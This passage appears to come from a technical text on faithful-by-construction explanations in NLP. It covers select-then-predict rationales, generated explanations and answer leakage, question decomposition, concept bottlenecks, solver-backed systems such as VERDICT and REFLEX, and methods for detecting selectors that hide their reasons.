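| Joint model | 90.8 | 64.8 | 55.6 |
| Pipeline | 89.1 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Human explanation only | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
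| Question and human explanation | 98.7 | 90.4 | 80.8 |

The pipeline was about 2 points less accurate than a model that wrote no explanation on E-SNLI, and about 16 points less accurate on both versions of CoS-E. Part of the loss came from poor explanations. The explaining model has to choose an answer implicitly before it can explain one, but its training never included the answers. When the answering model received the joint model's explanations instead, its accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 rose from 53.5 to 62.0 per cent.

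The other part comes from the design, because even good explanations may make little sense without the question. A person explained the hamburger answer with "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", which adds to the question but does not replace it. On CoS-E, adding the question to human explanations raised accuracy by 6 and 12 points. On E-SNLI it added only 1 point, probably because the annotators had instructions to write self-contained explanations. Other researchers also gave the answering model the question, and Latcinnik and Berant (2020) limited that model's complexity to make it rely more on the explanation. Adding the question supplies the missing context but gives up the guarantee, because the answer is then g(x, e) instead of g(e).

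The strict pipeline still guarantees that the answer depends only on the written explanation, and on the answer options if the model receives them. But unlike an extracted passage, which consists of words from the input, the explanation can contain anything, including false statements.

### Explanations that give away the answer

A selector can send a hidden signal only through its choice of words from the text, but a model that writes freely can state the answer in its rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues' joint model answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". Anyone given this explanation and the three answer options would pick "have fun", but the explanation gives no reason for that answer.

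An explanation's phrasing can also reveal the answer. One E-SNLI problem asks whether a woman standing behind a child on a swing is a young mother playing with her daughter. The human explanation is that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother". The phrase "does not imply" points to the neutral label even for someone who has read neither sentence. Such phrasing may be one reason human explanations alone were enough for 97.7 per cent accuracy.

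A common test of an explanation is simulatability, or how much better an observer predicts the model's answer with the explanation than without it. An explanation that reveals the answer inflates this score, since the observer only has to copy it. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, which Hase, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, reduces this inflation by having the observer also predict the answer from the explanation alone. If that prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. The final score is the average gain on leaking explanations and on non-leaking ones, with the two groups weighted equally.

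Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 questions, the observer is right 40 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, a gain of 50 percentage points. On the other 20, the observer is right 10 times without the explanation and 8 times with it, a loss of 10 points. The ordinary score is 38 points, because right answers rise from 50 to 88 out of 100. The adjusted score is 20, the average of 50 and −10.

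This adjustment is of little use for judging a pipeline. The answering model has to recover the answer from the explanation alone, so nearly every explanation that works will count as leaking. The adjustment therefore cannot separate an explanation that gives a sufficient reason from one that restates the answer. A builder could delete any sentence that names an answer option and see how far accuracy falls, but this would miss paraphrases. The human-written explanation, for example, uses "a good time", which is close to a paraphrase of "have fun".

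Wiegreffe and colleagues scored explanations by how much they helped an observer model, which also read the question, find the correct answer. On CoS-E v1.0, human explanations raised the observer's accuracy by 21 points, while the joint model's explanations lowered it by 6 and the pipeline's by 12. The researchers note that the score doesn't separate poor explanations from wrong answers, since a clear explanation of a wrong answer also misleads the observer.

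They concluded that pipelines suit such tasks poorly and tested whether the joint model's answers and explanations were at least connected. When they added increasing amounts of random noise to the input, both held up at low levels and broke down at about the same point. They describe this connection as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Sub-questions in separate contexts

Another approach divides the question so that no single step depends on all of it. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) used factored decomposition, in which a language model splits a question into simpler sub-questions and answers each in a separate context, without the original question. For StrategyQA's question about Aristotle and the laptop, the model would separately work out when Aristotle lived and when the laptop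 was invented. If the user had added "I think the answer is yes", the model would not see that remark when it dated the laptop.

The model then answers the original question from the sub-questions and their answers. If q₁ to q_n are the sub-questions and h is the model that answers them, the process is

a_i = h(q_i), y = N(x, q₁, a₁, …, q_n, a_n)

The guarantee holds for each sub-answer, which depends only on its sub-question. It does not hold for the final answer, because the model N still receives the original question x. The user's remark can also affect which sub-questions the model generates.

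The researchers measured faithfulness by planting cues towards a particular answer and by altering the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They rescaled the results to a 0-to-1 range and averaged them. Factored decomposition was much more faithful than chain-of-thought, but it kept only some of chain-of-thought's gain in accuracy. Accuracy across the five methods, including direct answers without reasoning, ranged from 72.8 to 86 per cent, so using separate contexts lowered accuracy by some part of that 13-point range.

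The average combines tests that gave conflicting results. When the model wrote the sub-questions and their answers in one context, its reasoning was less faithful than chain-of-thought in the tests with planted cues but more faithful in the tests that altered the reasoning. This version scored higher overall with the tests weighted equally, but the researchers make no claim about which test matters more. The gain from separate contexts is better supported because it also appeared in the tests with planted cues.

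Reading the sub-questions revealed two weaknesses. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that nobody could answer without more context, like "When was it invented?" In other cases, the sub-answers supported more than one option and the model picked the right one without discussing the choice, which left the deciding step out of the explanation. These results come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to how much accuracy a current model would lose.

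### Named concepts between the text and the answer

A concept bottleneck model scores its input on concepts that people can name, then predicts from the scores. CLARITY, a model presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, first selects spans of text, then maps them to concepts and predicts from the concepts only.

Suppose a hotel review reads "The room was spotless, but the receptionist was rude". A system of this kind might select "spotless" and "rude" and score cleanliness at +1 and service at −1. If the predictor counts service twice, the total is 1 − 2 = −1 and the verdict is negative. A user who learns that the receptionist worked for another hotel can remove "rude" or set the service score to 0, and the total becomes +1. CLARITY lets users edit both the selected text and the concepts. Either edit takes effect because the predictor has no other information about service.

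The pipeline therefore guarantees that the answer depends only on the concept scores, and that the scores depend only on the selected words, provided that the selector passes on only the words, not its internal representation of them. It does not guarantee that the scores mean what the concepts' names suggest. If a score can take any value between 0 and 1, the predictor could respond to the difference between 0.71 and 0.72, and the concept's name would not explain why.

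CLARITY's developers describe its accuracy as competitive, but accuracy alone would not show whether the concepts describe the input correctly. *Clarity* (2026), an unrelated paper that proposes a measure of the same name for concept bottleneck models, compares two such models on photographs of birds. The more accurate model activated many concepts that did not match the ones people had marked for the bird. The model that scored best on the measure used a small set of concepts, most of which were correct.

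EDUCE, an earlier method described in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), picks one excerpt for each concept and then decides whether the excerpt expresses that concept. It learns its concepts without human labels, so a reader has to infer what each one means from its excerpts.

*Concept Layers* (2025) moves the bottleneck inside a language model. It cuts the model in two and converts the vector passing between the halves into scores on named concepts. In its credit-approval example, a developer can reduce the "Politics" score before the vector returns to the model. But the later half is still a large neural network, and a long enough list of concepts could preserve nearly everything in the original vector.

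### Conditions and a fixed decision rule

Many important decisions, such as whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial, follow written rules but depend on facts scattered through ordinary text. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, in which a language model reads the documents and a solver makes the decision.

The language model turns the trial's criteria into a logical formula φ and looks in the patient's record for each condition that φ mentions. It marks a condition as observed if the record settles it, as imputed if a stated policy supplies a default value, and otherwise as unresolved. Call the observed and imputed facts S. The patient is eligible if φ and S can both be true. Suppose a trial requires patients to be at least 18, to have stage IV cancer and not to take blood thinners. The patient is 60 and has stage III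 cancer, and the record doesn't mention blood thinners:

φ: age ≥ 18 ∧ stage = IV ∧ ¬thinners

S: age = 60 ∧ stage = III

The patient facts S conflict with the eligibility criteria φ, so the patient is ineligible. The solver looks for values that satisfy φ while changing as few facts in S as possible. It can keep the age but must change the stage, so the stage is the pivotal condition. If the cancer progresses to stage IV, the solver can satisfy both formulas by assuming that the patient takes no blood thinners. The verdict becomes "eligible", and the system lists that assumption. For an eligible patient, the solver looks for the smallest change that would violate φ.

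The researchers prove that flipping the pivotal conditions always flips the decision. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the solver identifies pivotal conditions by finding values for them that reverse the verdict while the other facts stay the same. "Flipping" has to mean changing to such values. For a patient aged 15, age is pivotal, but changing it to 16 would not make the patient eligible. VERDICT avoids this confusion by reporting the requirement, at least 18, instead of a particular age.

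The theorem holds for any formula, including a wrong one. If the language model took "stage III" from a sentence about the patient's brother, a change to stage IV would still flip the verdict, even though the real patient might have no cancer. The researchers therefore limit the guarantee to the formal representation. It also does not cover the clinician's report, because a language model writes it.

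On 363 patient–trial pairs with GPT-5-mini, VERDICT had an F1 score of 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best matcher that used only a language model. A solver-based system that chooses among several kinds of solver scored 0.700, so a solver alone does not explain VERDICT's advantage. On another set of 552 pairs with GPT-4.1, its lead was smaller (0.900 against 0.884). A panel of five GPT-5 judges produced the reference labels for that set, and a clinician checked the panel's labels on only 32 pairs.

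The researchers traced the causes of all 59 errors VERDICT made on the 363 pairs. In 31, the benchmark's labels implied a different assumption about missing information, and in 14 the benchmark had judged a trial's relevance more loosely than strict eligibility. Only 10 came from misreading the text. Misreadings are more common than this count suggests, because many do not change the verdict. An audit found 94.3 per cent of criteria fully correct, and a typical trial in this set has nine criteria. If errors were independent, only about 59 per cent of such trials would have a flawless formula (0.943⁹ ≈ 0.59).

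Missing information also makes some verdicts weaker than they look. One patient had symptoms of a blood clot in the lung, and the trial required a diagnosis confirmed by imaging. The record confirmed only his age, but VERDICT answered "eligible" and listed 12 items to check at the first visit. The reference label was also "eligible", but the verdict means little more than "nothing in the record rules him out". The list of items is probably more useful to a clinician than the verdict.

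To test the theorem on whole records, the researchers had a language model rewrite the records of rejected patients so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer applied. Another model discarded bad rewrites, and each system then judged the remaining records. The table shows how often the verdict became "eligible". A clinician checked a sample of the accepted rewrites. The last column adjusts the rate for the share that the clinician judged valid, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

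| System | Accepted rewrites | Rewrites the clinician judged valid | Verdict flipped (%) | Adjusted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 388 | 7 of 15 | 84.3 | 80.9 (56.0–95.0) |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning, GPT-4.1 | 866 | 15 of 18 | 65.0 | 72.7 (65.0–82.3) |
| Criterion-by-criterion reasoning, GPT-5 | 602 | 13 of 17 | 59.5 | 67.3 (56.3–83.7) |
| Single prompt | 464 | 14 of 18 | 48.9 | 51.4 (39.8–67.9) |
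| Single prompt that asks for the changes needed | 807 | 14 of 16 | 57.7 | 55.8 (44.1–66.9) |

Language models that reject a patient for stated reasons often reject the same patient after those reasons are removed. Asking a model to list the changes that would make the patient eligible helped only a little. VERDICT did best, but it fell short of the 100 per cent that the theorem guarantees for the formal version, and its adjusted interval overlaps with most of the others. The clinician judged fewer than half of its 15 sampled rewrites valid, and only 9 made clinical sense. When a decision did not flip, the cause may therefore have been a bad rewrite or a new misreading. The experiment tested only changes from "ineligible" to "eligible".

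A more practical benefit is that VERDICT treats missing information consistently. Language models given explicit rules for unreported facts made decisions that matched the rules only 65 to 68 per cent of the time. Applying the rules condition by condition before the models decided raised this to 71 to 81 per cent. In VERDICT, a solver makes the decision, so two patients with the same recorded conditions get the same verdict.

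### Statements settled by a constraint solver

General knowledge questions have no written rules to formalize, but a language model can generate statements that bear on the answer. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) describes REFLEX, which turns each answer option into a statement and asks the model for further statements that would imply it. REFLEX repeats this for the new statements and adds the negation of each one. It then asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each implication holds, and records the model's confidence. The resulting network, called a belief graph, averages over 350 statements per question.

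The model's judgements often conflict. In one example, it accepted that heating ice melts it, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two facts together imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it rejected the conclusion. A constraint solver resolves such conflicts by reversing whichever set of judgements has the lowest total model confidence. The table uses invented confidences and ignores the rest of the graph.

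| Judgement | Confidence | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Heating ice melts it: true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Melting ice results in a puddle: true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| These two imply the conclusion: true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Heating ice leaves a puddle: false | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The cheapest repair is to accept the conclusion, which is the correct answer to the original question.

Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions with an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. They measured consistency as the share of implications with accepted premises whose conclusion the system also accepted. Consistency rose from 86–88 per cent to about 96 per cent on each set. Some rise was inevitable because the solver is designed to remove such conflicts. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4 to 79.9 per cent on one set, 74.0 to 75.0 on another and 80.2 to 80.0 on the third. The largest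 change was five questions out of 500. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, the most common causes were a missing implication and a false statement that the model had accepted, each in about 30 per cent of cases. For instance, the solver selected losing a lung as fatal because the graph didn't include the fact that people can live with one.

The faithfulness claim covers the system as a whole, not the language model's internal reasoning. This scope is right because the solver determines the final answer from the graph, so the guarantee applies to that step. But the model may have accepted "melting ice results in a puddle" for any reason, and its "yes" does not show that it uses this fact when it answers the question directly.

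REFLEX's explanation also omits part of what the solver received. After the repair, the system discards the implications that conflict with the final judgements and keeps the rest, which are consistent. A user who sees only these learns which statements support the answer, but not which objections the solver overruled or how close the decision was. For the guarantee to cover what the user sees, the system would have to show the original graph with its confidences.

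Those confidences include the model's direct rating of each answer option. If the model had rejected the puddle answer with a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.6, the repair with the lowest penalty would have been to reject the true statement that melting ice results in a puddle. The system would then have kept its wrong answer.

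## Whether the first stage's choice can itself be explained

REFLEX uses a constraint solver to settle conflicts between a language model's judgements, but nothing in the system explains why the model made those judgements. Every pipeline that begins with a learned model has a gap like this. Jain and colleagues concede that FRESH has it, and they leave explaining why it selects a particular rationale to future work.

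Newer designs have the same gap. *TEFM* (2026) describes a system for structured data in which a small neural network scores each record's features and keeps the highest-scoring ones, typically 5 to 30 per cent. The selected features must preserve predictive power, and there should be no more of them than necessary, but neither requirement concerns why the network selected them. Critics therefore object that a pipeline only moves the black box to the first stage.

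### A selector that has already decided

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, make this objection by constructing a misleading pipeline for classifying reviews:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full reviews, with no attempt to explain its answers.
2. Write a selector that runs this classifier. If the answer is positive, the selector passes on the first word of the review. If it is negative, the selector passes on the first two.
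3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's answer from these words. It only has to count them.
4. Disguise the signal. The selector now passes on the three most positive words if the classifier's answer is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative.
5. Train one neural network to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together, and use it as the selector.

The finished system looks like any other select-then-predict classifier. It is faithful by construction and its rationales look sensible, but the hidden classifier makes the decision and nobody can explain how. Zheng and colleagues argue that joint training could produce such a selector unintentionally, because a neural network that reads the whole text is flexible enough to learn to classify it. A user who does not understand the selector cannot rule this out. They conclude that accepting a rationale at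 face value is not really different from accepting an ordinary classifier's answer.

### How much of the decision the rationale explains

The construction proves that a pipeline can work this way, but not that trained pipelines usually do. Even in the extreme case, the rationale is exactly what the predictor received, but knowing this is useless because the predictor makes no decision of its own. At the opposite extreme, a selector that passes on a random span cannot have decided anything, so the predictor makes the whole judgement from words the user can read. This can work on long reviews, since annotators who read random spans for Jain and colleagues still labeled most of the film reviews correctly.

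In both cases the rationale explains the second stage. The cases differ in how much of the decision that stage makes, and the pipeline's structure does not determine this. The argument therefore shows that a rationale does not always explain the answer, but not that rationales explain nothing.

Zheng and colleagues also compare a rationale to an embedding, the list of numbers that an image classifier computes just before its final step. An embedding also condenses the input, and the final step depends only on it, yet few people would call it an explanation. The comparison is fair structurally, but words, unlike the numbers in an embedding, have a meaning outside the system. A person can read a rationale, form an opinion about the label and compare it with the system's answer. This tests whether the chosen words support the answer, though it doesn't reveal why the selector chose them.

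### The dominant selector

A rationale can pass that test and still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* attributes this to a dominant selector, which has already reached an answer from other evidence and selects a passage that leads the predictor to the same answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, the system wrongly classifies the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short" as negative.

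In this example, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But people avoid highlighting a country's name as a reason for a label. A selector trained to imitate their highlights therefore passes on "disappointed", even though its verdict depended on "Iran". The user thinks the system gave too much weight to one unhappy word, when the real fault is its bias against a country.

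The predictor learns to follow the selector's choice because selection makes the word a better sign of the label than it is in the full text, as with the comma in the punctuation code. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. The selector passes the word on in only 50 of these reviews, which it has already classified as negative from the rest of the text, and 45 of the 50 are negative. The predictor learns to give "negative" a probability of 0.9 when it sees "disappointed", although the word alone justifies only 0.6.

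"Disappointed" is ordinary evidence of a complaint, unlike the signal in a Trojan explanation. Comparing the rationale with human highlights would not expose the problem, since the two agree. However, if a review contains no complaint and the predictor responds to the ordinary meaning of words, the selector cannot easily lead the predictor to a negative verdict.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-then-predict system may really be a predict-select-predict system, in which the second prediction only repeats the first. They illustrate the consequences with a long, mixed review of a book holder. Two imagined systems both answer "positive", but one highlights only the word "nice" and the other highlights a selection that reads like a summary. If a user claims that the product's sturdiness did not affect the verdict, the first highlight cannot be used to check the claim, because the selector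 may have used the remarks about sturdiness before choosing "nice". The second seems to offer a better basis for checking it, but only if the selector really was summarizing, which the design does not guarantee.

A selector can also leave decisive evidence out of the rationale because the predictor doesn't need to see it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If the level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can tell from the kind of image whether troponin was abnormal, so the rationale omits the troponin result. The word "but" had the same role in the film review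 "The plot drags, but the acting is superb".

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training with a penalty on the number of selected features favours leaving out a feature that determines which others affect the label. They also measured this on three artificial datasets, in which one of eleven numbers was such a feature. That number mattered for every example, but the selector L2X included it only 24 to 62 per cent of the time, and the selector INVASE only 38 to 47 per cent.

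### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, called predict-select-verify. The predictor g reads the full text x and gives its answer y. A selector then looks for a passage e, and the system checks that the same predictor gives the same answer from the passage alone:

y = g(x), then find e in x such that g(e) = y

This guarantees that the passage is enough to lead the predictor to its answer. The selector cannot influence that answer, because the predictor produces it before the selector starts, so accuracy is exactly that of the full-text predictor.

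The method gives up the guarantee that text outside the passage did not affect the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call its highlights faithful by construction because they accurately describe the steps the system took. But the answer comes from the full text, so a word outside the passage can change it, and the system is not faithful by construction in the sense used here. The passage isn't meant to include everything the predictor used.

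Applied to the review about Iran, the method might still highlight "disappointed". The full-text predictor could answer "negative" because of "Iran", and the system could then find that "disappointed" alone also produces that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg are right that their method makes dominant selectors impossible, because the selector no longer affects the answer. But the user may still learn nothing about "Iran". The improvement is that the highlight now represents a weaker but true claim, that this word supports the answer.

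Many passages usually meet the condition, and some of them are uninformative, like the word "nice". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a contrastive version, which explains why the system gave one answer instead of another. The user names the answer they expected and highlights the words they think support it. If the predictor gives the expected answer from those words, the system searches for the smallest addition that brings back its original answer. In the review about Iran, the user might highlight "Interesting movie", from which the predictor answers "positive". If adding "Iran" turns the answer negative, the user can see the prejudice.

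The paper tries this on news stories with a BERT classifier. One story reported that a software flaw in Siemens phones might reduce the company's earnings. The classifier labeled it "science and technology" instead of "business". It gave the right answer without the headline, and any one of three parts of the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" and "Users") was enough to change the answer on the highlighted text back to the wrong one. A developer can use this to see where to look for the error. However, the paper offers only a few examples and does not measure how often such explanations help people.

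Zheng and colleagues object that the contrastive procedure runs the predictor on sentences with missing words. A model trained on complete sentences may respond to them arbitrarily, so its answer might not be evidence of how it behaves on the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained their classifier on randomly highlighted text, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Why the translator wrote this program

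The same question arises when the first stage is a language model that writes a program. The program shows everything the solver calculated, but nothing in the pipeline explains why the model chose that program. An unwanted influence on that choice can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the explanation.

In the contract that requires the recipient to return documents "promptly", for example, the verdict depended on whether the model set a limit of 14 or 30 days. The model might write 14 days when the recipient is a small, unfamiliar company and 30 days when it is a well-known bank, and neither program would mention the recipient's name. A prompt that pushes the model towards a particular verdict could affect the limit in the same way.

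The user is still better off than with the single word "disappointed", because the program shows the 14 days and a lawyer can challenge that number without knowing where it came from. A reader can spot a plainly wrong translation by comparing it with the question. The hidden influence matters most when several translations are defensible, because each program then looks reasonable on its own. A comment explaining the choice of 14 days would not establish why it was chosen, since the guarantee does not cover comments.

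A builder can test for a suspected influence by removing it. *COFT* (2026) describes a method for making a language model's reasoning fairer by replacing sensitive words in a prompt with neutral placeholders and comparing the model's outputs for the two versions. The same method would work for a translator: the builder would run it once with the company's name and once with a placeholder, then have a solver check whether the two formalizations are equivalent. If the limit changes from 14 to 30 days, the name may have influenced it.

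COFT depends on finding the sensitive words or their proxies first, and the paper says the method does not detect every implicit bias. A name could affect the translation through a detail that nobody thought to remove, such as an address. Models may also formalize the same question differently for no meaningful reason, so the builder should repeat the test and compare the results with those for harmless edits.

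### Editing the words that the selector left out

The corresponding test for a select-then-predict system is to change a word outside the rationale and rerun the whole pipeline. For the review about Iran, the builder could replace "Iran" with "Hawaii". The table shows four possible results, assuming that the predictor always gives the same answer for the same passage.

| Word passed on after the edit | Answer after the edit | What the result means |
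|---|---|---|
| disappointed | Negative | No sign that "Iran" mattered in this review |
| short | Negative | "Iran" affected the choice of rationale |
| Interesting | Positive | "Iran" affected the answer through the selector |
| disappointed | Positive | The predictor received something besides the word |

The last result is impossible in a correctly implemented pipeline, so the test also checks whether the guarantee holds. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the verdict positive. In a strict pipeline, the selector must then have passed a different rationale to the predictor.

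If a tester replaces "Iran" with "Hawaii", a changed verdict could reflect an attitude to Hawaii instead of Iran, because "Hawaii" may suggest holidays and make a review seem more positive. *COFT* avoids swapping in another identity for this reason, and avoids deleting the word because that would disturb the grammar. A tester could use both a placeholder and the names of several countries.

Zheng and colleagues measured how stable rationales are under edits that should make no difference. They trained two systems on five-class sentiment data, one with the REINFORCE method of Lei and colleagues and one with the differentiable mask of Bastings and colleagues. They replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives with synonyms, for example changing "great leaps of faith" to "big leaps of faith". Human reviewers judged that 91 of 100 sampled edits preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale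 was still adequate for all 91.

When an edit left the system's answer unchanged, the rationale still changed in 33.5 per cent of cases with the differentiable mask and 22.6 per cent with REINFORCE. Usually a single word entered or left the rationale. With REINFORCE, 78.3 per cent of the changes were at the edited word, but with the differentiable mask only 29.6 per cent were, and the others were often five or more words away. The differentiable mask was therefore harder to understand, although it was more accurate (47.3 per cent compared with 43.3).

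The counts include edits to words both inside and outside the rationale, so they do not show how often excluded words matter. Nor do the changes prove that the selector made a hidden decision, since a text may contain several equally good rationales. The counts are still a useful baseline. A lender might find that changing an applicant's sex alters the rationale in 30 per cent of cases, but this means little if replacing words with harmless synonyms alters it just as often.

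Zheng and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to predict the selector's behaviour. Graduate students with knowledge of machine learning saw ten of its decisions, then matched rationales to the original and edited versions of 20 sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, where guessing would give about 40. Reading ten rationales evidently does not teach people how the selector works, though a longer study might have found some learning.

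An edit test can show that a word mattered, but it cannot prove that no excluded word did. The tester has to think of the right edit, and some words may show an effect only when they are edited together. If the review had also mentioned Tehran, replacing "Iran" alone might have changed nothing.

### Making the unexplained part smaller

A builder can also limit what the selector is able to decide, for example by withholding the task from it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a selector that only summarizes, with no access to the question the predictor will answer. If the selector has no information that the review will be classified, nothing pushes it toward words that lead to a particular verdict. They considered this hard to achieve and said that no model at the time had the property. Withholding the task would also lower accuracy on tasks such as checking a claim against an article, where the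 relevant sentence depends on the claim. A summarizer also has its own biases, which may cause it to leave out something important.

Another option is a simple rule, such as passing on the last three sentences of every review. Everyone can see why the system selected those sentences, and no word in the review can influence the selection. FRESH's selection is only partly transparent, because its fixed rule depends on scores from a trained network.

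Selecting the same parts of every input can reduce accuracy. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, compared a method that chooses different parts of each image with one that always uses the same parts. On pictures of clothing, the fixed method was less accurate with ten patches of nine pixels than the adaptive method was with six. On handwritten digits, the difference almost disappeared once the methods could use more than thirty pixels. The loss of accuracy would probably be larger for text, where the important words can appear anywhere.

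A third approach leaves the selector free but changes how the predictor learns. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections instead of the selector's choices. In the earlier example, this predictor would give "negative" a probability of only 0.6 when it sees "disappointed". If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.8 when it sees "Iran" alone, the selector can reduce the prediction loss from 0.51 to 0.22 by selecting "Iran", which exposes the prejudice. A selector trained to imitate human highlights would still have a reason to prefer "disappointed".

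On the three artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the number that determined which others mattered. Jethani and colleagues also measured how much of each system's accuracy came from the selected features themselves, using a separate evaluator trained on random selections, which cannot have learned a code shared with the selector. On handwritten digits, L2X's selector passed a single pixel to its predictor, which was right 96.0 per cent of the time. Given the same pixel, the evaluator was right only 11.4 per cent of the time. For REAL-X the figures were 93.8 and 86.7 per cent. Nearly all of L2X's decision must therefore have been made in the selector, while REAL-X's predictor had real evidence to work with.

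REAL-X does not stop a selector from choosing its evidence to fit an answer, as Oosterhuis and colleagues show with a stricter test. Under their definition, a selector leaks if knowing which features it chose reveals something beyond the values of those features. For example, let the label be the sum of two fair coins, each worth 0 or 1. The selector shows only the first coin if both are 1, only the second if exactly one is 1, and neither if both are 0. Someone who sees only a first coin worth 1 should think the sum is equally likely to be 1 or 2, but someone who also knows the selector's rule can be certain it is 2.

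They prove that a selector is free of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the selected features. The edit test checks this condition. With both coins at 1, changing the hidden second coin to 0 makes the selector show the second coin instead of the first, so the selector leaks. One such example proves leakage, but proving its absence requires ruling out every possible example.

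Their method, SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), meets the condition by limiting what the selector can read:

1. The selector starts without access to any of the input and chooses a first feature.
2. It reads that feature and either stops or chooses another.
3. It repeats this, using only the features it has already chosen. It can never remove one.
4. When it stops, the predictor answers from the chosen features.

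The selector might always begin with the last word of a review. In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", it would read "superb" and stop, and the predictor would answer "positive". Changing "drags" or "but" could not affect the answer, because neither the selector nor the predictor has read them. The guarantee therefore covers both stages. If the selector makes random choices, changing words it never reads leaves the probabilities of the answers the same.

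The selector has to choose the first feature without seeing any of the input's values. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove this for the selection of a single feature when every combination of values is possible. If one feature were a coin flip and the selector showed it only when it was 1, doing anything else would reveal that it was 0. The network that chooses the next feature can still be hard to understand, but it uses only what is in the rationale.

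To test other methods for leakage, the researchers created a small problem with ten features, each 0 or 1, and calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit, so all four must leak. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, which the formula for the label made impossible without a hidden signal. REAL-X probably leaks because a selector that has already predicted the label can still pick whichever real evidence points to it, as the dominant selector does with "disappointed".

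Avoiding leakage did not reduce accuracy on new data. On one artificial dataset, SUWR scored 0.810 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.792 for the best of the other four methods and 0.818 for a predictor given exactly the relevant features. The researchers suggest that the other methods learned signals that worked only on the training data.

Their main experiments used artificial data and small images, not text. A selector that read one word at a time would need many steps for a document of several hundred words, and the researchers leave inputs with very many features to future work. Selecting a sentence at each step would be faster, but the selector would still have to choose the first sentence without knowing anything about the document's content.

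### Where an explanation can stop

One reply to the objection is that every explanation stops somewhere. If a builder added a component to explain the selector, someone could ask how that component chose its explanation. A pipeline can still be useful if it leaves less unexplained than an ordinary classifier does.

Debugging is the clearest case. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a rationale lets a developer check whether an error came from choosing the wrong part of the input or from drawing the wrong conclusion from the right part. If the selector selects "superb" and the predictor outputs "negative", the developer should examine the predictor. If the selector selects a sentence about the cinema's seats, the developer should examine the selector. Neither diagnosis requires knowing why the selector chose the passage.

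A person who disputes a decision can point to words the rationale omits or argue that the highlighted words do not support the answer. The pipeline lets them test the first objection by adding the missing words to the rationale and running the predictor again. The result may be unreliable if the predictor has adapted to its selector's usual choices, which is another reason to train it on random selections.

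Zheng and colleagues would not fully accept this reply. They ask what is interpretable about a system whose selector and predictor are both black boxes. The passage the selector gives the predictor is interpretable, but its value depends on how much of the decision is made after the selection. With L2X's single pixel, the selector had made almost all of the decision, so the unexplained part was no smaller than in an ordinary classifier. With REAL-X, most of the accuracy remained when a separate evaluator was given the same pixels.

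The reply is also weaker when the dispute is about the selector itself. If a rejected applicant suspects that a lender's selector chose two lines about income because of her sex, those lines cannot show whether it did. To find out, someone would have to change the sex on her application, along with anything else that reveals it, and run the selector again.
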